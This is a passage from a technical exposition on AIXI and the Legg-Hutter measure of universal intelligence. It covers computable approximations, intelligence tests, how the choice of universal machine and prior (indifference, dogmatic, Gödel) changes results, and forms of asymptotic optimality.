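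A policy that minimises expected reward in the mixture gets the lowest score. Leike and Hutter call it AIXI's twin sister. They point out that scoring very low is as hard as scoring very high, because replacing every reward r with 1 − r turns a minimiser into a maximiser. An agent that fails to learn should therefore score somewhere in the middle of the range.

Symmetric weights, which give each environment the same weight as a copy with inverted rewards, fix the middle of the scale. A policy that acts at random ignores its percepts, so if its value is V in an environment that never ends, its value in the copy is 1 − V. If no environment ends and the weights add up to 1, the policy scores exactly 1/2.

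Stochastic policies can reach every score between the lowest and the highest. If those were 0.2 and 0.8, an agent could score 0.65 by tossing a biased coin at the start and following AIXI with probability 3/4 and the minimiser with probability 1/4. Deterministic policies may be unable to reach some of these scores. In Leike's example, the weights put 0.999 on a single environment in which the first action leads to reward 1 forever or to reward 0 forever, so a deterministic policy scores either more than 0.999 or less than 0.001.

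### Storing AIXI's first moves

With an infinite lifetime, no computable policy achieves the maximum score, because none is optimal for the mixture. But computable policies can get arbitrarily close to that maximum. Leike and Hutter's proof uses an agent that stores AIXI's first k moves in a table and then repeats one arbitrary action forever.

Since the agent and AIXI take the same actions for the first k steps, their values differ by at most Γ_{k+1}/Γ_1 in every environment, and therefore so do their scores. With γ_t = 2^(−t) and k = 20, the difference is less than one millionth.

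The table needs a move for every sequence of percepts the agent might receive. With two possible percepts, 20 steps require 2^20 − 1 entries, or about a million. With 256 percepts, they require about 6 × 10^45. If γ_t = 0.99^t, the agent needs 1,375 steps to come within one in a million of AIXI, and even with two percepts the number of entries has 414 digits. The table is still finite, so the agent is computable even if nobody can find the table.

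The proof also works for policies other than AIXI, including the minimiser, because the same kind of table approximates their scores. For stochastic policies, Leike stores the probability of each action, rounded to a nearby fraction.

The result is consistent with Leike and Hutter's theorem that, for some universal machines, no computable policy stays within a certain margin of the highest value after every history. The intelligence score only counts value at the start, when everything after step k has little weight. An agent can therefore score near the maximum even if it learns for only 20 steps. Once its table runs out, it stops responding to its percepts, and its value from then on may be as low as the environment allows.

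### The measure as an upper bound

In June 2026, Genewein and colleagues, a group that includes Legg and Hutter, based their continuum of machine intelligence on the score. Human-level artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a point on this continuum where a system matches the median human on most cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is further along and surpasses large groups of experts in virtually every domain. They illustrate this level by imagining tens of thousands of experts working together on one problem for ten years. The continuum ends with AIXI.

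They call this use of the score "not literal" and assign no number to either AGI or ASI. They need the measure only to show that intelligence comes in degrees and has a maximum, so that it makes sense to discuss how a system might move from one level to the next.

The maximum applies to the average over all computable tasks, so a specialised system may still beat AIXI on a particular benchmark. Genewein and colleagues add that a fair comparison with a trained language model requires an AIXI that has already seen the same training data, because AIXI is a learning algorithm that starts with no data.

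They also acknowledge the objection that performance in all computable worlds may not be what matters in ours. One could count only the tasks that people care about now or will care about in future, but excluding the rest would invalidate many of AIXI's guarantees. One could instead keep every task and give more weight to the relevant ones.

We also cannot use the bound to measure how far an existing system is below the maximum, because neither AIXI nor the score is computable. Some algorithms approximate AIXI from below, but according to Genewein and colleagues, the brute-force versions need very rapidly growing amounts of computation for linear improvements in intelligence.

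### Sampling programs instead of computing their complexity

A practical test can't compute the complexity of each environment, sum over infinitely many environments or run for an infinite lifetime, so it has to replace all three. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, avoided calculating complexities by sampling programs at random. If each bit comes from a coin toss, a particular program of length n turns up with probability 2^(−n), so short programs appear more often. The agent's score is its average reward over the sampled programs. An environment's weight comes from all the programs that compute it, though the shortest one contributes the most.

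Legg and Veness used programs in BF, a language with eight symbols, and added a ninth that produces random numbers. At each turn, the program received the agent's latest actions and returned an observation and a reward between −100 and 100. Since no algorithm can identify all the programs that run forever, they discarded any that took more than 1,000 computation steps to respond. About 90 per cent stayed within the limit. A random first bit determined whether the rewards were inverted, so an agent that acted at random had an expected score of 0.

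They tested six kinds of agent, most of them on 10,000 sampled programs per test. With 100,000 steps in each environment, the ranking from lowest to highest was:

1. an agent that acted at random;
2. one that tracked the average reward of each action and ignored its observations;
3. three versions of Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the long-term reward of each action in each situation;
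4. MC-AIXI, a computable approximation to AIXI.

Legg and Veness had expected this order. In shorter runs MC-AIXI lost its lead, because its more complex model of the world took longer to learn. Giving it more computation for planning consistently raised its score, but letting it consider more history seemed to stop helping beyond a depth of eight.

Legg and Veness acknowledge that the ranking supports the measure only as far as one trusts their expectation, since matching it on six simple agents cannot confirm a definition of intelligence. They found similar results after minor changes to BF, such as a different number of tape symbols, but they did not try any other language.

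In the same year, *Analysis of first prototype universal intelligence tests* (Insa Cabrera, 2011) compared people with Q-learning to find out whether a test based on computational notions would place both on one scale and show the expected difference between them. The test did not show that difference. Legg and Veness report that people did no better than a simple version of Q-learning. The environments had three, six or nine states with random connections between them, and Legg and Veness suspect that such patternless environments suit algorithms better than people. If so, the result reflects the choice of environments more than the relative intelligence of people and Q-learning.

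### A test based on the difficulty of sequences

The most recent test in this tradition, C-test ONE, measures how hard a problem is instead of how often it should count. Hernández-Orallo presented it in *Artificiality's First Exam* (October 2026). It succeeds a 1998 test in which the task was to continue a sequence of letters. The older test's difficulty ratings were based on a search for the shortest program that generated each sequence. According to Legg and Veness, finding a 15-symbol program this way meant running more than two trillion programs.

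C-test ONE uses a language model as its universal machine and instructions in English as programs. One of its sequences begins H, H, L, B, B, C, N, O, F, and the rule is to take the first letter of each chemical element's symbol. The difficulty of a problem is the smallest value that a search can find for

c + log₂ τ

where c is the cost in bits of a hint that enables the reference model to continue the sequence correctly, and τ is the number of tokens (pieces of text) involved in working out the answer. A hint costs more bits the less probable the reference model considers it, given the visible part of the sequence. For example, a hint with probability 2^(−30) costs 30 bits, and if the model then needs 1,024 tokens, the difficulty is 40 bits.

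Only the reference model receives the hint, so a weak reference model can certify problems that much stronger models fail to solve without it. The test also excludes sequences with more than one reasonable continuation. For example, the next letter after a, b, b, c, c is c if the nth letter of the alphabet appears n times, but d if every letter after a appears twice.

Hernández-Orallo generated 151 problems, of which 107 gave consistent sequences when their rules were run repeatedly. With Qwen3-14B as the reference model, 71 of these had only one reasonable continuation, and the model certified 51. Twelve language models then attempted the problems three times each, and an answer counted as correct only if all five next terms were right.

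Harder problems had lower success rates, with a rank correlation of −0.79. The correlation was −0.78 for the cost of the hint alone, so including the number of tokens made almost no difference. A model's ability is the difficulty at which its estimated success rate is 50 per cent. For the ten models that also appear in the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, the correlation between ability and index score was 0.76.

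GPT-5.6 Sol was the strongest of the twelve. Its estimated success rate fell below one third at 190 bits, and the hardest certified problem was at 380, which leaves room to measure better models. But few problems lie in that range, and its width depends on the reference model. With Phi-4, the range was only 178 to 187 bits. With the smaller Qwen3-8B, there was no range because no certified problem was hard enough. The difficulties are also upper estimates, since the search may have missed a hint that needs fewer bits.

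C-test ONE shares the mathematics of Legg-Hutter intelligence but does not approximate the score. Its problems involve no actions that change what happens next, so it tests only prediction, for which Hutter's loss bound already identifies a good universal method. Legg and Veness also objected to the lack of interaction in the 1998 test, because such a test cannot show whether an agent explores.

The two measures also use complexity differently. Legg and Hutter weight an environment by the length of its description, which may have little to do with how hard it is to do well there. A board game can have short rules and still be hard to play well, while an environment with a complicated display is easy if it gives reward 1 for every action. Hernández-Orallo suggests extending the test to small games and measuring the complexity of a game's solution instead of its description.

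## Choosing the weights: how the universal machine changes the verdict

Legg-Hutter intelligence and balanced Pareto optimality both use the weights 2^(−K(ν)), which depend on the universal machine. *Law without law* (2017) follows the usual practice of fixing an arbitrary machine and defining everything relative to it. This is fairly safe for predictors, because theorems limit how much the choice can matter. Leike and Hutter showed that no such theorem can exist for AIXI.

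### What a change of machine costs a predictor

A predictor that always guesses the more probable bit under the mixture makes at most K errors on a computable sequence of complexity K. This is because each error at least halves the probability that the mixture assigns to the sequence so far, and that probability never falls below 2^(−K). Switching to another universal machine changes this bound by at most about c errors, where c is the length in bits of a translator between the two machines.

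*Stationary Algorithmic Probability* (Müller, 2010) describes an odd universal machine. Let s be the results of a million coin tosses. On an ordinary machine, a random program prints s with a probability of about 2^(−1,000,000). The odd machine prints s if its program is a single 0. If the program begins with 1, it runs the rest as an ordinary machine would. On this machine, a random program prints s with a probability of more than 1/2.

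But a predictor that uses the odd machine makes at most one more error over those million bits than one that uses the ordinary machine. The odd machine's predictor predicts s until a bit differs from s. That error rules out s, and the two predictors make the same predictions afterward.

An agent may never get such a correction, because its odd expectation may concern an action it never takes. Stuart Armstrong gives an example in the forum post *Versions of AIXI can be arbitrarily stupid*. In two environments, Heaven and Hell, the agent earns a small reward ε at each step as long as it outputs only 0. Any other output leads to reward 1 forever in Heaven and 0 forever in Hell. If ε is 0.01 and Hell has more than 100 times the weight of Heaven, any other output has an expected reward below 0.01 per step, so the agent always outputs 0. Both environments respond identically to 0, so the weights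 never change.

### The indifference prior

The initial weights are called a prior. Leike and Hutter's first bad prior makes every policy Bayes-optimal for an agent with a finite lifetime of m steps.

It relies on a second way to get a mixture from a universal machine, which is to feed the machine random bits as its program. The probability of some percepts is then the probability that the machine prints them. Suppose there are two actions, and let U be an ordinary universal machine. The new machine U′ works as follows:

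1. It reads the first m bits of its program as a key, with one bit for each step of the agent's life.
2. At each step where the key has a 1, it swaps the agent's action for the other one. Where the key has a 0, it leaves the action alone.
3. It runs the rest of the program on U, using the altered actions.

U′ is universal, because a key of m zeros makes it behave exactly like U. But the key of a random program is a series of coin tosses, so the altered actions are also coin tosses, whatever the agent does. The percepts and rewards therefore have the same probabilities for every policy.

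The two-step example shows how this removes the benefit of learning. Take the environment (0,1), in which only arm 2 pays, and apply the four possible keys:

| Key | Arm that pays at step 1 | Arm that pays at step 2 | Always arm 1 | Arm 1, switch after a 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 01 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 11 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both policies average 0.5. With more than two actions, the key shifts each action by some number of places around a cycle, and the argument is the same.

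Leike and Hutter call this machine unnatural. All its programs are longer than m bits, and it works only for a lifetime of m steps, since an agent that lives longer can benefit from choosing well after step m. The machine is no better for predictors. Because every program is longer than m bits, the guarantee for predictors allows more than m errors, so it doesn't rule out getting all of the first m predictions wrong. The indifference prior therefore doesn't show that agents are worse off than predictors.

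### The dogmatic prior

The second construction does show this, and it works for an infinite lifetime. Choose any computable deterministic policy π, such as "always arm 1", and a small number ε, here 0.01. Leike starts from any universal mixture ξ and changes its weights in two steps:

1. For each environment ν, construct a copy that behaves exactly like ν as long as the agent follows π. Once the agent departs from π, the copy gives reward 0 forever, which Leike calls hell.
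2. Leave each environment 1 per cent of its original weight and add the other 99 per cent to the weight of its copy.

The copies are computable in the same sense as the originals, so they were already in the class. Every environment still has a positive weight, and the new mixture ξ′ is as universal as ξ.

As long as the agent follows π, each copy gives the same percepts as its original. Bayes' rule therefore never changes the split of 99 to 1. After any history h that follows π, the agent compares two values:

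following π: V_ξ^π(h)

departing from π: at most 0.01 · 1 + 0.99 · 0 = 0.01

Following π has the same value under ξ′ as under ξ, because the copies and originals behave identically as long as the agent follows π. Departing from π has a value of at most 0.01, even if it leads to reward 1 forever in all the original environments. Whenever following π has a value above 0.01, π's action is therefore the only optimal one.

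Suppose the true environment is a bandit in which arm 1 gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.1 and arm 2 with probability 0.9. An agent with the dogma "always arm 1" learns that arm 1 gives an average reward of 0.1. Since this is more than 0.01, it has no reason to try arm 2, and it gets 0.1 per step instead of 0.9. Only an early run of zeros that pushed its expectation below 0.01 could make it switch. Leike and Hutter give a similar prediction example. If the dogma is a policy that predicts every third bit correctly and gets the others wrong, AIXI gets an average reward of 1/3, less than the 1/2 it would average by tossing a coin.

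The new mixture hardly affects a predictor. Every environment keeps at least 1/100 of its old weight, which is more than 2^(−7), so programs for the old machine need at most 7 extra bits on the new one. The predictor's error bound therefore rises by at most 7, while the agent in the bandit loses 0.8 per step forever. If ε is one in a million, the translation takes 20 bits, and the agent obeys the dogma as long as it expects more than a millionth of the maximum reward from doing so.

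These priors are consistent with the earlier result that a Bayes-optimal agent with a growing horizon learns to act optimally in bandits. That agent's mixture contains only environments in which no mistake is permanent, so it contains no hells. AIXI's mixture does contain hells, because its class includes every computable environment.

### A difference of one bit

In the two-arm example, a much smaller change of machine is enough. The buddy environment, where arm 1 gives 0 at first and then a reward if the agent keeps choosing it, gets weight q. The four original environments share the rest equally.

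"Always arm 1" then scores 0.5 for every q, while the learning policies score 0.625(1 − q), because they earn nothing in the buddy. The scores are equal at q = 0.2. The learning policies are best below that value, and "always arm 1" is best above it.

A weight of 0.2 each means all five environments have the same complexity. The stubborn policy wins on a machine where the buddy's shortest program is one bit shorter than the others, and the learning policies win on a machine where it is one bit longer.

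The buddy keeps the agent on arm 1 by offering a reward for staying, which hell copies could not do. Suppose we replaced the buddy with hell copies of the original four environments. After a 0 from arm 1, the agent would know that arm 1 will never give a reward. It would then switch, because it would lose nothing by leaving and might gain something in an original environment.

### What this does to intelligence scores

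Leike and Hutter derive several corollaries about the Legg-Hutter score.

**Any computable policy is nearly the most intelligent for some universal machine.** One example is a policy that does nothing. Let k be so large that the rewards after step k hardly matter. Only finitely many histories are possible in k steps, and the policy has a positive expected value after each of them because some environments reward every action. If ε is below the smallest of these values, the dogmatic prior built with ε makes AIXI do nothing for the first k steps, so AIXI scores almost the same as this policy. AIXI has the maximum score for its own weights, so the policy's score is close to that maximum.

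**Some versions of AIXI score near the minimum under the original measure.** The first k moves of the policy that minimises expected reward under that measure form a computable table, so the table can serve as the dogma of another AIXI. That AIXI is optimal for its own mixture but close to the worst possible for the original one.

Any given AIXI scores badly on some measure, and showing this does not require a dogmatic prior. If a measure puts 99 per cent of its weight on an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to reward 0 forever and any other first action leads to reward 1 forever, AIXI scores at most 0.01, and every policy that starts with a different action scores at least 0.99.

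With a finite lifetime, every deterministic policy is Bayes-optimal for some universal mixture. Such a policy is a finite table, and with a small enough ε the dogmatic prior makes each of its actions the only optimal one. The indifference prior, by contrast, uses a single mixture under which all policies have the same value.

A weak guarantee remains. If every environment keeps at least 1 per cent of its weight, every policy keeps at least 1 per cent of its score. A policy that scored 0.9 is then guaranteed only 0.009. A 100-fold loss of weight can therefore divide an agent's score by nearly 100, whereas a predictor makes only about 7 more errors, the base-2 logarithm of 100.

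Balanced Pareto optimality is equivalent to having the highest score, so it depends on the universal machine in the same way as the score does. In his 2005 book, Hutter wrote that he expected AIXI to be universally optimal. Leike says these results seriously challenge that claim.

### The forum debate

Some commenters under Armstrong's post doubted that the agent was doing anything wrong, since staying put is sensible if you believe that any change probably leads to hell. Armstrong replied that hell is probable here only because someone chose a language that makes it so. Another commenter objected that an agent with a bad prior will obviously make bad decisions. That is true, but many people, Armstrong included, had thought AIXI was ideally smart up to some finite constant, and had not realized that a universal prior could be this bad.

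One suggestion was to ignore probabilities below, say, one in a billion. This doesn't help, because the hell environments have a high probability.

Another suggestion was that any ordinary programming language, chosen without special tricks, should avoid the problem. Armstrong shared this intuition but pointed out that it is not a proof. One reason to believe it is that, in an ordinary language, a program for a hell copy usually has to contain a program for the original environment as well as a description of the dogma. It is therefore longer and has less weight than the original, whereas the dogmatic prior gives the copies 99 times as much weight as the originals. But the agent's choice depends on the total weight of all the environments in which departing from the dogma is bad, compared with all those in which it is good, and the length of a single program doesn't determine how those totals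 compare.

A third proposal was a learning phase in which an operator forces the agent to try various actions. This works well against the dogmatic prior above, because a single forced departure followed by any reward above 0 refutes every copy that sends the agent to hell for that departure. But a different prior could put the weight on environments that send the agent to hell only for departures after training ends. One commenter made a similar point with an environment that no acceptable amount of training would rule out, identical to ours except that wonderful things happen if the sun blows up.

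The participants also disagreed about whether a correct prior exists. One thought there must be a true measure of complexity, on which 16 is simpler than 13 because 16 is 2^2^2, though this measure might be unknowable.

### Müller's search for a natural machine

Müller had already tried to find something like a true measure of complexity. He started from the idea that unnatural machines are hard to simulate. His unnatural machine simulates the ordinary one after reading a single 1, but the ordinary machine needs about a million bits of instructions to simulate the unnatural one.

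Suppose we feed random bits to a universal machine. After each bit, it treats the rest of its input as some machine would, possibly a different one, so the bits produce a random walk from machine to machine. The walk excludes bits that would lead to a machine that is not universal. If the walk spent a fixed share of its time at each machine in the long run, those shares would be natural weights for the machines. Odd machines would get little weight, and averaging over all machines with these weights would give every string a probability that doesn't depend on the choice of machine.

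Müller proved that no such shares exist. He constructed a series of universal machines M_1, M_2, M_3 and so on. M_i reads i bits, then turns into an ordinary machine if they are all zeros and into M_{i+1} otherwise. The chance of continuing is 1/2 at the first machine, 3/4 at the second, 7/8 at the third, and so on, and the product of these chances is about 0.289. A walk that enters the series therefore has at least that chance of never leaving it. Müller compares this to a computer virus.

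Shares do exist for some smaller sets of machines. In Müller's example, a certain bit string resets every machine in the set to one fixed machine, so the walk keeps returning there. But someone has to choose the string and the fixed machine, and the weights depend on that choice.

He also gives a more general reason for the failure. If a set of machines has well-defined shares, relabelling every machine's outputs by a computable one-to-one rule, such as exchanging all zeros and ones, produces another set with well-defined shares. The theory gives no reason to prefer one labelling over another. The set of all universal machines already contains every relabelled version, so all strings that can trade places in this way would need the same probability. There are infinitely many such strings, so they can't all have the same positive probability. Physics has the same ambiguity when a gas is described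 as a string of bits, since the positions could come before or after the velocities.

Müller concludes that every attempt to remove the dependence on the machine must fail. The argument is convincing for methods that treat all labellings alike. One could still appeal to something outside the theory, such as which computers are easy to build, but the resulting measure would depend on facts about our universe.

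### Requiring short translations

A more modest proposal is to pick a reference machine and accept only machines that translate to and from it with short programs. Part of this idea goes back to Hutter's 2005 book. The restriction limits how much bias can be hidden in a machine. Leike calculated upper bounds on the lengths of both translations for his bad machines. In the table, U is the reference machine, and the right-hand column leaves out a constant.

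| Prior | Extra bits to run U's programs on the bad machine | Extra bits to run the bad machine's programs on U |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference | m | K(U) + K(m) |
| Dogmatic | 7 for ε = 0.01 | K(U) + K(π) + K(ε) |
| Gödel | 0 | K(U) + K(Peano arithmetic) |

A limit on the length of translations would exclude the indifference prior for long lifetimes, since a lifetime of a million steps requires up to a million bits. It would also exclude dogmas that take a long time to describe. But this dogma would pass any reasonable limit, because "always arm 1" and the number 0.01 both have very short descriptions. Even an interpreter for one everyday programming language written in another takes far more than 7 bits.

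The Gödel prior, Leike's third example, shows that even a translation of length zero does not protect some agents. It targets AIXItl, a computable approximation to AIXI that searches for proofs in a formal system such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. AIXItl considers only programs that provably never overestimate the value they will achieve, and follows the one with the highest estimate.

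The Gödel machine is identical to U except that, before running any program, it spends some time searching for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic. If it found one, it would output a value of 2, although no value can exceed 1. Assuming Peano arithmetic is consistent, this never happens, and the machine always behaves like U. But a proof that some program never overstates its value would also prove that Peano arithmetic is consistent. By Gödel's theorem, Peano arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, so AIXItl never finds a program it is allowed to follow. AIXI doesn't rely on proofs, so it is unaffected.

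Leike and Hutter themselves object that the proposal only moves the choice to the reference machine. If that machine is dogmatic, its close neighbours may well be dogmatic too.

### Averaging over all machines

If no machine is special, one could use all of them. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (Young, 2026) does this for prediction. Each universal machine has its own mixture, and a second set of weights, the hyperprior, determines how much each mixture counts.

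Young proves that this gives exactly the same class of mixtures as before. In one direction, a weighted average of mixtures is also a weighted average of environments, and every environment still has a positive weight. For the other direction, let ξ be any universal mixture and c any average of the kind Young describes. Since c is in the class of environments, ξ gives it some weight. Removing a small part δ of that weight and rescaling the rest gives another universal mixture ξ″. Then ξ = (1 − δ)ξ″ + δc, which is an average over mixtures with most of its weight on ξ″.

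The dogmatic prior is a universal mixture, so it is also an average over all machines under some hyperprior. Averaging therefore replaces the choice of a machine with the choice of a hyperprior, which is equally unconstrained.

Young instead aims to describe ideal learning from a dataset of separate sequences. If the hyperprior gives the true source of the data a weight of 1/1,024, the method's total excess loss is less than 10 bits, however large the dataset is, so the average excess loss per sequence goes to zero as the dataset grows. Young describes learning from a dataset as equivalent to switching to a universal machine that suits the data better.

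So data might lead a dogmatic agent to abandon its dogma. Records of other agents that departed from the dogma and did well would count against the hell environments, at no risk to the agent. But Young's theorems are about prediction, and the agent would also have to assume that what happened to others would happen to it. A prior can put most of its weight on environments where that assumption is false.

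### Accepting that intelligence is relative

Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence that depends on the choice of machine. This position is coherent, and comparisons between agents remain meaningful as long as everyone uses the same machine. We then state the machine along with the score, much as we state the frame of reference along with a speed. On this view, Legg and Veness's ranking of six kinds of agent is a ranking for BF, the language they tested.

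If intelligence is relative to the universal machine, the central claim about AIXI becomes much weaker. Calling AIXI the most intelligent agent then means only that it scores highest by the weights it uses, which is equally true of an AIXI whose dogmatic weights make it do nothing. Speeds can be converted between frames of reference if we know how the frames move, but we can infer very little about an agent's score on one machine from its score on another unless the two machines give nearly the same weights.

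### Doing without weights

In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, the economists Jeff Dominitz and Charles Manski reject the appeal to Occam's razor. They find the word "simplicity" vague and say that people differ enormously in how they interpret it. They know of no serious basis for believing that simpler environments are more likely to be the true one, and say that simple and complex things exist side by side, as particles do with galaxies, or single people with nations. They accept that simplicity can affect how much computation an algorithm needs, but say that this gives no reason to think the world is simple.

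Kolmogorov complexity is precise once someone has chosen a machine, so the complaint about vagueness applies only to that choice. Anyone who weights infinitely many environments also has to favour some of them. This doesn't justify giving the simple ones the most weight, so the second objection stands.

Dominitz and Manski would first discard dominated options and then choose among the rest. They discuss two criteria that need no weights. *Maximin* means choosing the option whose worst outcome is best. *Minimax regret*, which Manski has long favoured, means measuring how far each option falls short of the best possible value in each environment, then choosing the option whose largest shortfall is smallest.

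Minimax regret gives a sensible answer in the original two-arm example. "Always arm 1" has a regret of 1 in (0,1), where it earns 0 when it could have earned 1. A learning policy that tosses a coin to choose the first arm has a regret of 0.25 in both (0,1) and (1,0), and no policy has a smaller maximum regret. Maximin doesn't distinguish between the policies, because they all score 0 in (0,0).

Adding the buddy changes the answer even though the buddy has no weight. The agent now does best by tossing a biased coin at the start. With probability 2/3 it starts with arm 2 and switches after a 0, and with probability 1/3 it always pulls arm 1. Its largest regret is then 1/3. The answer depends on whether the buddy is in the class, however far-fetched the buddy is.

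Pareto optimality and maximin do little to narrow the choice of policy over all computable environments. Leike and Hutter proved that no policy is dominated, so discarding dominated policies removes nothing. Maximin ranks all policies equally because one environment always gives reward 0, which makes every policy's worst case 0.

Minimax regret is hardly a better criterion. Consider environments that each have a secret sequence of actions and give reward 1 until the agent first deviates from it, and 0 from then on. With two actions, any policy matches the first t actions with an average probability of 2^(−t) over all possible sequences. With γ_t = 2^(−t), its average value over these environments is 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + … = 1/3, while the best possible value in each is 1. Every policy therefore has a maximum regret of at least 2/3. An agent that tosses a coin at every step has a chance of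 2^(−t) of acting like the best policy for the first t steps in any environment, so its regret never exceeds 2/3, and no learning agent can do better by this criterion.

Dominitz and Manski would probably blame the class of environments. In their view, intelligence shows mainly in specifying a realistic set of possible environments. If the set is too small, some options look dominated when they are not, and if it is too large, bad options are not ruled out. They use the word "nihilist" for someone who considers almost everything possible and so ignores credible information. They admit that "realistic" is hard to define, and that telling a decision-maker to be realistic only moves the vagueness elsewhere.

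## Asking for optimal behaviour in the long run instead

Asymptotic optimality instead measures how close a universal agent eventually comes to the best possible value in whichever environment it is in. It needs no weights, because the agent has to succeed in every environment of the class. It also excludes many policies. For example, "Always arm 1" fails because in the two-arm environment (0,1) it earns 0 at every step when it could earn 1. Success in a buddy environment was enough to make this policy Pareto optimal, but it can't make up for this failure.

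### Three forms of the criterion

Let V*_μ(h) be the highest value any policy can achieve in environment μ after history h. The gap V*_μ(h) − V_μ^π(h) is the value an agent loses by continuing with π instead of switching to the best policy for μ. Both values are fractions of the remaining weight Γ_t, so the gap doesn't shrink just because little weight remains.

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, defined a strong and a weak form of the criterion, and Leike studies a third. Each form concerns the histories that π itself produces, and π has to meet it in every environment of the class:

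- strong: the gap approaches 0 with probability 1;
- in mean: the expected gap at step t approaches 0 as t grows;
- weak: the average of the gaps over the first t steps approaches 0 with probability 1.

Suppose arm 1 always gives 1, arm 2 always gives 0, and γ_t = 2^(−t), so that half of the remaining weight is always on the next reward. An agent that pulls arm 2 with probability 1/t at step t satisfies the strong form, because its gap at step t is at most 1/t. It still never stops making mistakes, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … is infinite.

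If the agent instead starts a run of two pulls of arm 2 with probability 1/t, it meets the criterion in mean and in the weak form, but not in the strong form. The strong form fails because, infinitely often, the agent has just made the first pull of a run, so another bad pull is certain and the gap is at least 1/2. An agent that pulls arm 2 at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on meets only the weak form, because the gap is certain to be at least 1/2 at each of those steps. The strong form implies both of the others, but in general neither of those implies the other.

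### When a Bayesian agent succeeds

In the 2002 paper that contains the proof of Pareto optimality, Hutter also proved a theorem about long-run performance. Suppose there are policies π_1, π_2, π_3, … such that an agent that switches to π_t at step t has a gap that approaches 0 in every environment of the class. Hutter calls such policies self-optimizing. If they exist, the gap of the Bayes-optimal policy π* approaches 0 too. The proof again uses a weighted sum:

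w(μ | h) · (gap of π* in μ) ≤ Σ_ν w(ν | h) · (gap of π* in ν) ≤ Σ_ν w(ν | h) · (gap of π_t in ν)

The first inequality holds because no gap is negative, and the second because π* has the highest value in the mixture after h. The last sum approaches 0 by assumption. With probability 1, the posterior weight of the true environment μ stays above some positive number, so the gap of π* in μ also approaches 0.

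Leike reports that the theorem has caused great confusion because Hutter's 2005 book doesn't make clear which histories the theorem is about. The policies π_t have to do well in every environment ν after the history that the Bayesian agent has produced in μ, even if ν would have led to a different history.

Self-optimizing policies exist for ergodic Markov decision processes. In a Markov decision process, the next percept depends only on the latest percept, called the state, and the latest action. Hutter calls the process ergodic if some policy visits every state infinitely often, so that no mistake is permanent. A self-optimizing policy for this class can ignore the history, act at random for a while to estimate the probabilities, and then act optimally according to the estimates.

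The share of the remaining value lost to the random phase must shrink to zero, so the agent's horizon must grow. With γ_t = 1/(t(t+1)), a random phase of 1,000 steps takes up half of the remaining weight if it starts at step 1,000, but only 0.1 per cent if it starts at step one million. With γ_t = 0.99^t, the same phase takes up more than 99.99 per cent whenever it starts.

A Bayesian agent with a fixed horizon can therefore fail even in a bandit. Suppose arm 1 always gives 0.6. Arm 2 always gives 1 in one environment, which has weight 0.1, and always gives 0 in another, which has weight 0.9. With γ = 1/2, staying with arm 1 is worth 0.6. Trying arm 2 is worth only 0.37, because it gives an expected reward of 0.1 on the next pull and 0.64 on average afterwards, when the agent knows which arm is better. The agent therefore never tries arm 2, and if arm 2 does give 1, the agent's value stays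 0.4 below the optimum forever. With γ above about 0.93, the agent would try arm 2.

No policy is self-optimizing for the class of all computable environments, even with a growing horizon. Suppose action 1 always gives reward 1/2, and the first use of action 2 leads to reward 1 forever in one environment and to reward 0 forever in another. After a history of only action 1, a policy that takes action 2 with probability x, and otherwise stays with action 1, falls short of the optimal value by (1 − x)/2 in the first environment and by x/2 in the second. These two gaps add up to 1/2, so they can't both approach 0.

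This means the theorem doesn't cover AIXI, but it doesn't show that AIXI fails. An agent that takes action 2 has no gap afterwards in either environment, because its later actions make no difference.

### Why a Bayesian agent stops exploring

Hutter conjectured that AIXI was weakly asymptotically optimal over all computable environments. In 2010 Laurent Orseau proved that neither AIXI nor any other Bayes-optimal policy has this property, whatever positive weights it uses.

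Leike's version of the proof starts with an environment μ in which action 1 gives 1/2 and exploring with action 2 leads to a long run of zeros. If the agent explores at step t, the run contains all but 1/t of the remaining weight. Suppose a Bayesian agent in μ explored infinitely often. Three facts would then conflict:

1. Whenever the agent starts to explore, its true value is at most 1/t, which approaches 0.
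2. A Bayesian agent learns to predict the results of its own policy, so the value it expects approaches its true value, and at those moments also approaches 0.
3. The posterior weight of μ never falls below w_μ, because μ is deterministic and the agent has seen nothing that contradicts it. Staying with action 1 is worth 1/2 in μ, so the best policy for the mixture is always worth at least w_μ/2 when the agent is choosing between the two actions.

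The agent therefore explores for the last time at some step t_0. Let ν be identical to μ until after t_0, when action 2 starts to give reward 1 forever. ν is computable because a program for it needs only a program for μ and one extra number. The agent receives the same percepts in ν as in μ, so it keeps taking action 1. From then on it earns 1/2 when it could earn 1, and this difference of 1/2 never shrinks, so the agent fails even the weak form.

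Orseau calls this the "good enough effect". It differs from the failure under a dogmatic prior, which a better choice of weights can prevent. Here, stopping is optimal under the agent's own mixture, because the agent expects to lose more reward by exploring again than it would gain.

### Why the strong form requires randomness

Lattimore and Hutter proved that no deterministic policy is strongly asymptotically optimal over the computable environments, for any computable discount. If γ_t = 0.99^t and the environment gives a reward of 1/2 for action 1 and 0 for action 2, a policy that is about to take action 2 for 29 consecutive steps has a value of at most 0.374, while the optimum is 0.5. A strongly asymptotically optimal policy must therefore stop making such runs after some step T.

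Another computable environment is identical until T, but after that, 29 consecutive uses of action 2 unlock a reward of 1, which the agent gets for the 29th use and every later one. The policy never completes such a run, so it earns at most 1/2. Switching permanently to action 2 would give 28 rewards of 0 and then 1 forever, which is worth 0.755.

A stochastic policy can avoid this problem, for example by taking action 2 at step t with probability t^(−1/29). Since this probability approaches 0, so does the gap in the original environment, even in the middle of a run. The chance of 29 uses in a row is about 1/t, and these chances add up to infinity, so such runs still keep occurring. However, the policy improves very slowly, and at step one million it still takes action 2 with probability 0.62.

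Many deterministic policies can't satisfy the weak form either. For any computable one, the environment used to prove that AIXI isn't computable rewards only departures from that policy, so the gap is 1 at every step. Even an incomputable deterministic policy fails if γ_t = 1/(t(t+1)). Half of the remaining weight at step t then lies in the next t steps, so the agent would have to keep exploring for as many steps as it has already taken, which prevents its average gap from going to zero.

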